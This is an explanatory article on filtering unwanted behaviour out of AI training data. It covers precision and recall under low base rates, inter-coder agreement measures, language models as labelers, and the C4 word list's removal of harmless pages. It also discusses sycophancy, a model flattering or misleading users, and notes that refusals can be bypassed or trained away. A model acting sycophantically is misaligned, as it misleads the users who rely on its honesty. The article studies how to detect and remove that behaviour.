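# Filtering an unwanted behavior out of training data without losing legitimate capability

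## How a data filter works and how its errors are counted

Training data filtering deletes examples from an AI model's training data so that the finished model lacks some knowledge or habit. A *data filter* scores every training example and removes those that seem to teach something unwanted. Developers have used filters to target insults and obscenity, information about weapons, and the way chatbots answer.

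Developers filter training data because a finished model is hard to correct. The usual safeguard is to train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but Rathi and Radford (2026) point out in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that users can get around refusals with specially worded prompts, and that anyone with a copy of the model can undo them with a little further training. If the model never learned the material, there is much less to recover. However, every filter misses some of the text it should remove and removes some that is harmless or useful, and much of the difficulty is in measuring how much of each has happened.

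### The stages of training

A language model is a program that produces text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. It learns to do this from examples, in stages. In *pretraining*, the first and largest stage, it learns to predict general text, most of it from the internet. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the technology for policymakers, describes pretraining runs that last weeks or months, use tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, and cover billions or trillions of examples. The result is a base model, which can continue a document but often goes off topic when asked a question.

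*Supervised fine-tuning*, or SFT, comes later and uses far less data. The developer pairs example requests with the kind of answers they want, and the model learns to imitate those answers. Another model often writes the answers, in which case it is called the *teacher* and the model in training is called the *student*.

A filter can be used before pretraining or before fine-tuning. The steps are much the same, but the scale differs enormously, and so do the examples. An example in pretraining might be a web page or a journal article, while in fine-tuning it is a single exchange.

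### From a target to a trained model

The *filter target* is the behavior or knowledge that the developer wants to keep out of the model. *Knowledge* here means facts or skills, such as how to grow a virus in a laboratory. A *propensity* is a way a model tends to behave, such as insulting people or inventing sources. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a set of commitments for developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI), similarly lists model capabilities separately from model propensities, which it describes as "inclinations or tendencies of a model to exhibit some behaviours or patterns". Deception appears on both lists, which makes sense because a model can be able to deceive but rarely do so.

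Then someone has to label a sample of documents as inside or outside the target. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, assembled 198,184 labeled documents, about a third of them inside the target, to train a filter against biology that could help someone make a weapon. Experts had already sorted the scientific papers in the sample. Because a web-scale dataset contains much besides scientific papers, the researchers also had one language model rewrite papers as lectures, exams and articles, and another label ordinary web pages. The people or models who label documents, called *coders*, do not always agree, and some of their agreement is due to chance. Careful studies therefore report chance-corrected agreement, which is the agreement beyond what coders would reach by assigning labels at random at their usual rates.

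Developers use the labeled sample to train a classifier, a smaller program that reads a document and returns a score, usually between 0 and 1. The classifier must need little computation per document because it may have to read the entire dataset. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, a study of weapons information at the AI company Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) got their highest test score by prompting a large model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a written description of the target. Running that model over every document would have taken too much computation, so they scanned the dataset with a much smaller one. O'Brien and colleagues reduced computation by using a word list to select documents with at least two listed terms, and their classifier read only those. The whole filter added less than 1% to the computation that training required.

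The developer picks a *threshold* score and removes every document that scores above it. The developer then trains a model on the remaining documents, ideally alongside a twin model trained on the unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues built their filtered dataset from a larger pool so that both twins saw the same number of examples. Otherwise, a drop in the filtered model's ability might have come from having less text overall rather than from the removal of particular text.

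Finally, the developer tests both models on the *forget domain*, which a model should be bad at after filtering, and the *retain domain*, which it should still be good at. *Collateral loss* is the drop in legitimate capability that the filter causes. Rathi and Radford chose medicine as their forget domain, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and watched biology most closely in the retain domain because it overlaps so much with medicine. When the target is a propensity, exam questions are of little use, so the developer counts how often the model shows the behavior over many prompts.

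### Precision, recall and the base rate

Suppose a dataset holds a million documents, and 10,000 of them show the unwanted behavior. The *base rate*, the share of the dataset that belongs to the filter target, is then 1%. Suppose a classifier, at the chosen threshold, flags 90% of the target documents and 2% of the harmless ones.

The filter removes 9,000 of the 10,000 target documents and misses 1,000. It also removes 2% of the 990,000 harmless documents, or 19,800. More than two thirds of the 28,800 documents it removes are harmless.

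*Recall* is the share of all examples of the filter target that the filter removed, here 9,000 out of 10,000, or 90%. *Precision* is the share of removed examples that belonged to the target, here 9,000 out of 28,800, or 31%. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless documents that the filter removed, here 2%. The share of deletions that were mistakes is a different number, 69% in this example.

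Researchers often compress precision and recall into one number, the *F1 score*, which is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It stays close to the smaller of the two, so excellent recall cannot make up for poor precision. The filter above has an F1 of 0.46.

On a test set of 5,000 target documents and 5,000 harmless ones, the same classifier with the same threshold flags 4,500 of the target documents and 100 of the harmless ones. Recall is still 90%, but precision is now 98% and F1 is 0.94. Precision and F1 are higher only because this test set has far fewer harmless documents for each target document, which leaves fewer chances for false positives.

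The dependence is exact. With recall *r*, false positive rate *f* and base rate *b*,

precision = *r* × *b* / (*r* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

and one can work out what the same classifier would do to datasets of different composition:

| Base rate | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 98% | 0.94 |
| 10% | 90% | 83% | 0.87 |
| 1% | 90% | 31% | 0.46 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 4% | 0.08 |

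At a base rate of one in a thousand, the filter deletes about 22 harmless documents for every one that it should have deleted.

Biologists faced this problem well before the builders of data filters did, because they often look for a few positive cases among many negatives. Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, simulated a classifier with fixed recall and a fixed false positive rate. Its precision fell from 0.87 with one positive for every nine negatives to 0.39 with one for every 99. They also warn against plain accuracy, the share of all documents that the classifier sorts correctly. The filter in the worked example sorts 97.9% of the million documents correctly, but a filter that removed nothing would reach 99%.

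Researchers disagree somewhat about which measure to prefer when positives are rare. In *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) recommend plotting precision against recall. They argue that the more common ROC curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate, can look good even when most of the flagged items are false positives. Richardson and colleagues reply that the ROC curve isn't misleading, because it describes the classifier regardless of how common positives are, whereas precision describes the classifier on one particular dataset. To evaluate a filter, I would measure recall and the false positive rate on the test set, then combine them with the base rate of the data the filter will actually process to compute precision.

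Someone building a filter can measure recall and the false positive rate on the test set, then compute precision from these and the base rate of the data that the filter will actually process.

That calculation assumes that harmless documents in the test set are about as likely to be wrongly flagged as those in the real data, which is not always true. The word list of O'Brien and colleagues had a recall of 98% on their test documents, with a precision of 58% on one test set and 44% on another. Many of the harmless test documents were biology papers or web pages that the list had already flagged, and by the paper's figures the list flagged more than half of the harmless test documents. In the pretraining data it flagged 8.42% of all documents. Neither precision figure therefore applies to the pretraining data. Target documents are much rarer there, which lowers precision, but most web pages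 contain few of the listed terms, which raises it. In practice, nobody knows the true number of target documents, so developers have to estimate recall from labeled samples.

### Moving the threshold

A lower threshold removes more documents of both kinds. How many more depends on how the classifier's scores spread out. If the scores of target documents and of harmless documents each form a bell curve of the same width, the classifier from the worked example could also run at these settings:

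| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Target documents removed | Harmless documents removed | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 0.1% | 6,000 | 990 | 86% | 0.71 |
| Middle | 90% | 2% | 9,000 | 19,800 | 31% | 0.46 |
| Low | 98% | 10% | 9,800 | 99,000 | 9% | 0.16 |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle removes 3,000 more target documents and 18,810 more harmless ones, or about six harmless documents for each target document. Lowering it again, from middle to low, removes another 800 target documents and 79,200 harmless ones, or 99 for each.

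Of these three settings, the high threshold has the best F1, yet it leaves 4,000 target documents in the data. F1 weights a missed document and a wrongly removed document equally, and developers have no general reason to do the same. A missed recipe for a weapon may matter more than a hundred lost biology pages. If the target is a mildly annoying turn of phrase, a wrongly removed document matters more than a missed one.

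Researchers set the threshold in different ways. Rathi and Radford used the one with the best F1 score for most experiments, then tried a range of settings that removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. O'Brien and colleagues preferred to remove too much rather than too little. Lowering their classifier's cutoff from 0.5 to 0.0105 raised the share of documents removed from 2.02% to 4.96% in the last part of pretraining, where developers concentrate higher-quality text. Chen and colleagues used a cutoff of 0.939, but the two cutoffs can't be compared directly because different classifiers score on different scales.

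### Why an accurate classifier may not change the model

Precision and recall measure how closely a classifier's output matches the labels. They don't measure what the model learns from the documents, so a filter can score well and still fail to produce the intended behavior in the model, or score poorly and still produce it.

A filter can correctly remove text that would have taught the model nothing. The hundredth copy of an encyclopedia entry is as much a target for removal as the first, but deleting it may make no difference to the model. Text that looks harmless can also teach what the filter is supposed to keep out. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, learned basic French from occasional scraps in its English training documents. A classifier would have been right to label nearly all of those documents as English.

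Rathi and Radford accept that their classifier is a stand-in for their real goal of removing whatever data improves the model in the forget domain. Their medical filter still worked well, so the stand-in can be a good one. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), a study of how to make unwanted knowledge harder to restore, gives the same caution about finer methods, including those that estimate each document's influence on the model. Even these methods only predict what a model will learn from the remaining text.

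Collateral loss also depends on where the mistakes fall, which precision does not measure. The 19,800 harmless documents removed in the worked example are 2% of the harmless text, and losing them would have little effect if they were spread evenly across subjects. But a classifier makes most of its mistakes on documents that resemble the target. If all 19,800 came from a field with 40,000 documents in the dataset, the model would lose about half of its training documents on that field, and precision would still be 31%.

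Glarou and Jaggi removed the documents that scored highest for medical content, up to 20% of all tokens, and measured the increase in loss. Loss is higher when the model gives the correct answer a lower probability. In their largest model, it rose by 1.27 on medical questions, 0.44 on biology questions, and 0.03 on general questions. An average over every subject would have hidden the damage to biology. To avoid this problem, O'Brien and colleagues split MMLU, an exam that covers 57 subjects, and reported ordinary school and college biology separately from the subjects outside biology.

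Chen and colleagues tested two classifiers on documents written by language models. Their prompted classifier reached an F1 of 0.96 and their small fine-tuned one 0.94. Filtering with the small classifier alone worked, but when they added the prompted classifier as a second step, the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on weapons questions than a model trained on unfiltered data. They suspect this happened because the real pretraining documents differed too much from the generated ones used to measure F1.

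## Whether people agree on what counts as the behavior

Precision, recall and F1 are only as trustworthy as the labels used to compute them. If two careful readers can't agree on whether an answer flatters the user, a classifier with an F1 of 0.95 may have learned only one reader's opinion. Social scientists faced this problem much earlier in *content analysis*, where researchers use written rules to sort newspaper articles, speeches or broadcasts into categories. They have procedures for checking that the results depend on the texts rather than on who read them.

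### Writing the rules and testing them

The *codebook* is the set of written rules, which defines each category, gives examples and covers borderline cases. Researchers train the coders on practice texts, then have at least two of them label the same documents independently. When the coders disagree, the researchers look for the gap in the codebook, revise the rules and test again.

Coders can easily lose their independence. Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, warns against choosing close acquaintances as coders, giving them training that nobody writes down, and letting them settle doubtful cases by consensus. These practices raise agreement for reasons that aren't in the codebook, so a new team with only the codebook would not get the same labels. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, found similar habits among researchers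 who label language data. Many add rules during labeling or use long-term collaborators who already know the study's purpose. It is safest to use disagreements on one sample to fix the codebook, then measure agreement on a fresh sample once the rules are final.

Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, followed much of this procedure for web pages. They wanted a filter that would remove a page promoting self-harm but keep one about suicide prevention, although the two may share most of their vocabulary. Their codebook therefore has three labels instead of the usual two. A page is Safe if it has nothing to do with the listed harms, Topical if it discusses a harm neutrally or to educate, and Toxic if it promotes the harm or explains how to do it. Coders label each page separately for hate and violence, ideological harm (which includes misinformation), sexual content,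 illegal activity, and self-inflicted harm. Under illegal activity, an IBM page on ethical hacking is Topical and a guide to buying drugs on the dark web is Toxic.

A random sample of the web contains few difficult pages, so Mendu and colleagues first had OpenAI's GPT-4 Omni cut a million pages down to about 50,000 candidates. From these they chose pages on every kind of harm, and added some unrelated ones to make 491. Two experts from their own company, Microsoft, labeled each page independently, then discussed their disagreements to refine the rules. Their agreement was 0.77, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

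### Correcting agreement for chance

Suppose two coders read the same 1,000 documents and flag those that belong to the filter target:

| | B flags | B does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flags | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| A does not flag | 20 | 940 | 960 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

They agree on 960 documents, or 96%. But each coder leaves most documents unflagged, so they would agree on most of them even if they flagged documents at random. The most common correction for this is Cohen's kappa:

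κ = (*A*ₒ − *A*ₑ) / (1 − *A*ₑ)

Here *A*ₒ is the observed agreement and *A*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each coder flags. Both coders flag 4% of the documents. By chance, they would both flag 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016 of them and both pass over 0.96 × 0.96 = 0.9216, which makes *A*ₑ 0.9232. Therefore

κ = (0.96 − 0.9232) / (1 − 0.9232) = 0.0368 / 0.0768 ≈ 0.48

Chance alone would give about 92% agreement, and the coders covered just under half of the distance from there to 100%.

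Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

*D*ₒ is the observed disagreement and *D*ₑ is the disagreement to expect if someone pooled all the labels and dealt them out at random. For two coders and two labels, Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives a shorter form:

α = 1 − (*n* − 1) × *d* / (*n*₀ × *n*₁)

The two coders together assign *n* labels, *n*₁ of them flags and *n*₀ not, and disagree on *d* documents. In the example, α = 1 − (1,999 × 40) / (1,920 × 80), also about 0.48.

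Kappa and alpha differ in how they treat a coder who flags more than the other. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, object that kappa counts each coder's personal habits as part of chance, so a systematic disagreement can raise the score. If coder A had flagged all 40 disputed documents and coder B none, A would have flagged three times as many documents as B, yet kappa would have risen slightly, from 0.479 to 0.485, while alpha would have stayed the same. The difference between the two measures is usually about this small. Artstein and Poesio recommend alpha, or another measure that pools the coders, for testing whether a codebook gives repeatable labels. Alpha also works with more than two coders, with missing labels, and with scales on which some disagreements are worse than others.

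### Agreement about rare documents

If the same two coders disagreed on 40 documents out of 1,000 but both flagged 480 of the rest, raw agreement would still be 96% and kappa would be 0.92. Kappa is only 0.48 in the first example because flagged documents are rare. Most filter targets are also rare, so anyone labeling data for a filter has to decide whether to rely on raw agreement or kappa.

Statisticians have argued for decades over how to measure agreement between coders. *Liberal-Conservative Hierachies of Reliability Estimators* (2024) describes growing complaints since 2013, although kappa and alpha remain the most popular measures. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) reports that the statistician Kilem Gwet finds it unacceptable to estimate chance agreement as if coders had assigned every label at random.

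Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities*, tested the objection by having more than 300 people judge the lengths of bars on a screen. Because the researchers knew the right answers, they could estimate how much agreement came from guessing and subtract it to get the true agreement. They grouped the judgments into 384 sessions that varied in difficulty and in how evenly the answers were spread. True agreement averaged about 0.55 when the answers split evenly and 0.56 when they split 99 to 1, but kappa fell from 0.37 to 0.04. Raw agreement predicted true agreement best, followed by AC₁, a measure that Gwet designed to avoid the problem.

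Artstein and Poesio defend the low scores. When nearly every document belongs to one category, two coders can agree and be right almost all the time while hardly being able to recognize the other category. They show that if the coders flag equally often, kappa for a rare category is close to the share of one coder's flagged documents that the other coder also flagged. In the worked example, that is 20 out of 40. This is the more useful number for a filter, because the developer will delete the flagged documents.

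If A flags 40 documents and B flags none, they still agree on 96% of the documents. Kappa is 0, but AC₁ is 0.96, the same to two decimal places as for the original pair, who shared half of their flags. Something similar happened in *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of social media comments about harm from AI. Two annotators checked the output of an automated pipeline and judged most of it correct. On some subsets one of them gave every item the same label, and kappa fell to 0.000 while AC₁ and raw agreement stayed high. The paper treats the zero as an artifact, which is reasonable if the aim is to show that the output was mostly correct. For a filter, the zero would matter, because it would mean there was no evidence that the two annotators could recognize the same errors.

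The bar-length experiment doesn't overturn this, because it measures agreement over both common and rare items. But it does show that careful coders can still get a low kappa. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports alpha, kappa and raw agreement together for this reason. Reporting the full table of counts would be even better.

Rare targets also leave little evidence for measuring agreement. In the example, 60 documents were flagged by at least one coder, and the 95% confidence interval for kappa runs from roughly 0.34 to 0.62. Researchers therefore add extra target documents to the sample, as Mendu and colleagues did. But their model labeled only 2.1% to 4.1% of pages in three large web datasets Toxic, so their experts' agreement score of 0.77 may not carry over to random pages, just as precision measured on a test set may not.

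### How much agreement is enough

Content analysts customarily call an alpha above 0.8 good and allow tentative conclusions between 0.67 and 0.8. Krippendorff proposed these cut-offs in a 1980 book, though Artstein and Poesio point out that he proposed the lower one very cautiously. He later treated 0.8 as the minimum for any serious purpose, and called even that "a pretty low standard". Medical researchers often use a more generous scale, on which the worked example's 0.48 would count as moderate agreement. Artstein and Poesio conclude that choosing a cut-off is "little more than a black art".

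Even poor coders usually agree more often than chance would predict, so the standard should be higher than that. How much higher depends on how much harm a wrong label does. A codebook with an alpha of 0.7 may be good enough to estimate roughly how much of a dataset is toxic, but a developer who plans to delete every flagged document, and can't tell afterward which deletions were mistakes, has reason to require a higher alpha.

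The kind of disagreement matters as well as the amount. Artstein and Poesio describe simulations by Dennis Reidsma and Jean Carletta in which programs could learn well from very noisy labels if the errors were random, but labels with high agreement could still mislead them if the remaining errors followed a pattern. A classifier trained on enough documents will mostly average out a coder's occasional misclicks, but if the coder always flags news reports about violence, the classifier will learn to flag them too. The disputed documents are therefore worth reading even when alpha is high.

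### Agreeing on the wrong thing

*Reliability* is how closely coders reproduce each other's labels, and *validity* is how well the labels capture what the researchers meant to measure. Unreliable labels are a sign of a problem with the coders or the rules, but agreement among coders doesn't show that the rules are right. Artstein and Poesio compare coders to witnesses who give the same false account because they share a prejudice.

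A codebook can easily be reliable but target the wrong thing. Coders who flag every page containing the word "suicide" will agree almost perfectly, but they will remove the prevention pages that Mendu and colleagues wanted to keep. The same can happen with *sycophancy*, the tendency of a model to please its user at the expense of honesty or accuracy. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers too often measure it by easily observed behavior, such as whether the model agrees with the user, changes its answer under pressure, or makes a factual error. But a model may agree because the user is right, or change its answer because the user has supplied new evidence. It can also mislead through praise or omission without stating anything false.

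In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) had a language model score 8,830 chatbot responses from 1 to 5 for sycophancy, and also score how far each one refused the request. A yes-or-no verdict based on refusal explained only 29% of the variation in the sycophancy scores. Many of the prompts asked for praise or approval and contained nothing to refuse. A filter built on refusal labels could therefore be very consistent and still leave most sycophantic answers in the data.

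Coders can also agree because they share a background. Mendu and colleagues acknowledge that their codebook does not account for cultural differences, and give the example of a page recommending head massages, which might offend people in cultures that hold the head sacred. Two coders who did not know about that belief would both call the page harmless. Adding coders from other backgrounds might reveal the problem, but someone would still have to decide whether the filter should target such pages, because measuring agreement cannot settle that question.

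### Context and degree

Sycophancy is hard to code partly because the same words can be honest in one conversation and flattering in another. Li and colleagues wrote a codebook with three conditions. The user must have expressed a belief, a preference or a view of themselves; the response must shift toward it; and the shift must make the response less sound, for instance by leaving a false premise unchallenged. Warmth or agreement alone doesn't count. When three coders applied the rules to 48 items, their agreement (alpha) was 0.67 for the final label and between 0.46 and 0.72 for the separate conditions. These figures are rough because the sample is small, but they suggest that even with carefully written rules, agreement may only just reach the lower customary cut-off.

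People agree more when the question is clearer. In *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, three of the authors judged whether answers were sycophantic and reached a kappa of 0.87. When they classified the type of drift in the model's reasoning, kappa for each pair fell to between 0.35 and 0.46. Because these raters had also designed the study, outsiders working from the written rules might agree less on both questions.

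Agreement also falls when raters have to judge how much of a behavior is present. Keough's human raters reached a kappa of 0.58 when judging whether a response was sycophantic, but only 0.21 when scoring sycophancy from 1 to 5. This is weak evidence about people in general, because the five raters were Keough, three family members and one other person, and he had deliberately chosen responses on which his model judge was inconsistent. In *FIGS* (2026), a test designed to avoid penalizing empathy, trained raters showed a similar pattern, giving the same severity score on a four-point scale only 53% to 55% of the time. They were within one point of each other 91.9% of the time, but two people choosing scores at random would be that close 62.5% of the time.

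Alpha can be calculated so that small disagreements count less than large ones. In an example from Hayes and Krippendorff, five people rated the tone of 40 newspaper articles on a four-point scale, and alpha was 0.76 with this weighting but 0.48 when all disagreements counted equally. The higher figure suits a study of average tone, but a filter has to keep or delete each example. If it deletes everything rated 2 or higher, a rater who gives a response 1 and another who gives it 2 have made opposite decisions, so the developer should also measure agreement on which side of the cut-off each example falls.

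Deception is also hard to label consistently, because a false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes it is false, and a document rarely shows what its author believed. Labelers will agree more if their instructions limit the target to cases where the text reveals the belief, such as a story in which a character plans to lie. But the labels would then leave out some deception, and a filter trained on them could easily miss lies that the text doesn't expose.

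### Language models as coders

People can't label billions of documents, so developers give the codebook to a language model. Its labels are often close to human labels. In *Talked Out of the Truth*, the model's kappa with each human coder was 0.90 to 0.93 on whether an answer was sycophantic, but 0.28 to 0.48 on the type of drift, which people also found hard to label. Mendu and colleagues turned their codebook into a prompt for GPT-4 Omni, whose Toxic labels had a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.79 when compared with their experts' labels.

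Comparing a model's agreement with a human majority to the agreement between individual people can make the model look better than it is. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), three people and GPT-4o labeled 300 responses for one form of sycophancy. Pairs of people agreed 75.2% of the time on average, while GPT-4o agreed with the majority of the three 81.5% of the time, a kappa of 0.63. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because a majority of three is steadier than any one of its members. If there were only two labels to choose from, 75.2% agreement between pairs means that each person matched the majority about 88% of the time on average, counting their own vote.

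A prompt that works for one model may fail for another. Mendu and colleagues refined their prompt on GPT-4 Omni, which reached an F1 of 0.83. With the same prompt, Gemini 2 Flash reached 0.64, Gemma 2 27B reached 0.35, and a version of DeepSeek's R1 found only 3% of the Toxic pages. Newer models would probably do better. Still, by the standards of content analysis, these results mean that the written rules were incomplete. GPT-4 Omni's labels depended partly on how that model interpreted the prompt, much as long-term collaborators can rely on shared understandings they never wrote down.

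Keough's judge model voted three times on each response, and the votes agreed at a kappa of 0.83, far above the agreement among his human raters. This kappa measures how consistently the model repeats its own verdicts, which content analysts call *stability*. It is little evidence of whether another reader of the same rules would reach the same verdicts.

Two different models may not be independent either, especially if they learned from similar text or if one learned from the other's labels. Suppose that 40 of 1,000 documents belong to the target, and both models flag the same 30 of these and the same 20 harmless news reports. The models agree perfectly, so their kappa is 1, but they miss a quarter of the target documents, and 40% of what they flag is harmless. An expert who labeled every document correctly would have a kappa of 0.65 with either model.

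Mendu and colleagues had this problem with news reports. Under their codebook, a page that reports a hateful statement without endorsing it isn't Toxic, but the GPT-4 Omni prompt often got such pages wrong. The prompt's precision was 0.73 and its recall 0.61 on hate and violence, compared with 0.89 and 0.87 on sexual content. The researchers then used the prompt's labels to train HarmFormer, a model small enough to scan large datasets. HarmFormer reached an F1 of 0.85, but the prompt had also labeled the test pages. Most of HarmFormer's false positives were again reporting pages, and the researchers attribute some of the noise to the prompt mislabeling them.

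When HarmFormer and the prompt both label a news report Toxic, their agreement is therefore weak evidence that the label is right. On a separate set of short texts that OpenAI published for testing content moderation, HarmFormer's F1 was 0.73. Those texts differ from web pages in length and subject, so the drop from 0.85 doesn't measure the inherited error exactly. To measure it, the researchers would have to run HarmFormer on pages that people had labeled independently, including enough news reports to count the mistakes. A developer could then use those counts to correct estimates of what the filter removes.

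## The C4 word list and the harmless pages it removed

In 2020 Colin Raffel and colleagues at Google published the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, a dataset of English web pages for training language models. They built it by applying simple filtering rules to the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They removed lines that didn't end in punctuation, pages with fewer than five sentences, and pages that a language detector gave less than a 99% probability of being English. They also removed every page that contained any word on a public list, the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words".

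C4 used a very simple filter to remove hateful, obscene or sexual text. It searched each page for words on a list and removed the page if it found a single match. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) traces the list to a search engine, which used it to keep bad words out of the suggestions that appear as people type. A false positive hardly matters there, because people can still type the word themselves. In C4, a false positive removed the whole page. Developers later used C4 to train T5 and the Switch Transformer, two of the largest English language models of their time.

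### Recovering the deleted pages

Anyone could read the word list, but few people could see what it had removed. Raffel and colleagues had released the scripts that built C4, and running them cost thousands of dollars. Dodge and colleagues ran them and published the dataset at three stages:

| Version | Pages | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| All pages identified as English | 1.1 billion | 1.4 trillion |
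| After every rule except the word list | 395 million | 198 billion |
| After the word list as well | 365 million | 156 billion |

The last two rows differ only by the word list, so the difference between them is the set of pages the list removed. It removed about 30 million pages, which were 7.6% of the total but held 21% of the tokens. Removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens, and surviving pages about 430. This is probably partly because a longer page is more likely to contain a listed word, whatever its topic.

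Dodge and colleagues drew a random sample of 100,000 removed pages and used an algorithm called k-means to group them into 50 clusters by vocabulary. The grouping gave more weight to words that were frequent on a page but rare in the rest of the sample. Only 16 of the clusters were largely sexual, and these held 31% of the pages. Other clusters concerned science, medicine, law, politics, religion, gaming and infant care.

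The filter's precision was probably higher than 31%, the share of removed pages in mainly sexual clusters, because some of the other clusters consisted of hate speech, which was also meant to be removed. The clusters also mix different kinds of pages, and nobody labeled the individual pages with a codebook. Still, about 21 million of the removed pages were in clusters that weren't mainly sexual, and many of those were plainly harmless.

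The list also missed a lot, since people can write hateful or lewd text without using any listed word, for instance through innuendo. Mendu and colleagues' model later labeled at least 2.1% of C4 Toxic. If they sampled the standard version of C4, the word list had failed to remove more than seven million such pages. This figure doesn't directly give the list's recall, because their definition of Toxic is broader than the list's target and includes misinformation and guides to fraud.

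The filter also affected T5's English vocabulary, which the model's builders derived from the filtered text. That text contained none of the listed words, so T5 has no token for "sex" and receives the word in two pieces, "s" and "ex".

### Whose pages the list removed

Dodge and colleagues also estimated each page's dialect of English. They couldn't identify who wrote the pages, and thought it ethically questionable to try, so they used a statistical model that other researchers had trained on 60 million tweets with known locations and US census data on race and ethnicity. They assigned each page to the dialect the model rated most probable. The word list had removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English.

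These rates depend on a model built from tweets, which may sort web pages less accurately than tweets. In the finished dataset, 97.8% of pages were in White-aligned English and 0.07% in African American English. The removal rate implies that African American English made up about 0.11% of pages before the word list ran, so the list worsened the shortage, but most of it already existed.

To study pages about particular groups, the researchers searched for 22 sets of identity terms, such as "Muslims", "females" and "lesbians". For each one they calculated the pointwise mutual information between the term and removal, which compares how often the two occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

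PMI = log [ *P*(term and removal) / (*P*(term) × *P*(removal)) ]

A positive value means that pages with the term were removed more often than average. Terms for sexual orientation had the highest values, well above those for race and ethnicity. The researchers then read a random sample of 50 removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay". In this sample, 22% of the pages mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Several were about same-sex marriage or dating.

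So most of the removed pages in this small sample were pornographic, presumably because pornographic sites use the same words as category names. A high removal rate for a group therefore does not by itself show that the classifier made more mistakes about that group. But the list also removed harmless pages, from which a model could have learned how people ordinarily write about being gay. Dodge and colleagues expected models trained on C4 to do worse on text by and about minorities, but they did not train models to test this.

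Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, applied the same list to sentences that named real people, taken from a 2024 snapshot of Common Crawl. It removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men. For people from formerly colonized countries and minorities, the figures were 3% for women and 1.6% for men. The most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the filters removed was pornographic actor, so some of this gap also comes from sexual content that the list was meant to remove. The five listed words that matched most often were "dick", "sex", "porn", "ass" and "nude". "Dick" is also a man's name, and because the sentences were chosen for naming people, some of its matches were probably names.

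### Words with several senses

*Word-sense disambiguation* means working out which meaning of a word a writer intends. "Virus" can mean an infectious agent or a malicious program, and "sex" can mean an act or a category on a medical form. A word list treats these senses alike. People rarely notice the ambiguity because the surrounding words resolve it, and a program can use those words too.

One simple method starts with examples of the word whose sense people have already labeled. Suppose that 70% of the labeled uses of "virus" are medical and 30% are about computing, and that the word "patient" appears near 10% of the medical uses and 0.5% of the computing ones. When a new sentence has "patient" near "virus", the odds that the sense is medical are

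(0.70 / 0.30) × (0.10 / 0.005) ≈ 47 to 1

If "file" appears near 0.5% of medical uses and 15% of computing uses, a sentence with "file" instead gives odds of about 13 to 1 in favor of computing. A word like "infected", which is common near both senses, barely changes the odds. A program can multiply together the evidence from many neighboring words, but it will be overconfident if those words tend to occur together. Newer classifiers learn such patterns from whole passages, using the words on both sides of a term.

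Distinguishing between the senses of a word would have kept some medical pages in C4, but it would not help with an article on preventing self-harm, which uses "self-harm" in the sense the filter is meant to catch. The article differs from a harmful page in the writer's purpose. Mendu and colleagues created their Topical label for such pages, which made up between 3.4% and 10.6% of their web datasets. A filter that recognized harmful subjects perfectly but ignored the writer's purpose would therefore probably delete more discussion of harm than promotion of it.

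Even with detailed instructions, a large language model often wrongly flagged pages about self-inflicted harm as Toxic. The GPT-4 Omni prompt had a recall of 0.83 in this category but a precision of only 0.59. These figures are rough because the test set had just 12 Toxic pages of this kind. They are consistent with the model finding 10 of the 12 and wrongly flagging seven others.

Reclaimed slurs are harder still to filter. The same sentence can be friendly between members of a group and insulting from an outsider. The C4 list includes one such word, which Dodge and colleagues note is less offensive when a Black speaker says it. Often nothing on the page shows who the speaker is, so context can't settle whether the word is offensive. A filter that removes every instance will remove more text from the communities that have reclaimed the word.

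### Using a word and mentioning it

Philosophers distinguish the *use* of words from their *mention*. Someone who writes that dogs bark is using the word "dogs", while someone who writes that "dogs" has four letters is mentioning it. The same distinction applies to whole statements. Someone who quotes the claim that a vaccine is dangerous in order to refute it is mentioning the claim, not making it. *Counterspeech*, which answers hateful or false statements, contains many such mentions.

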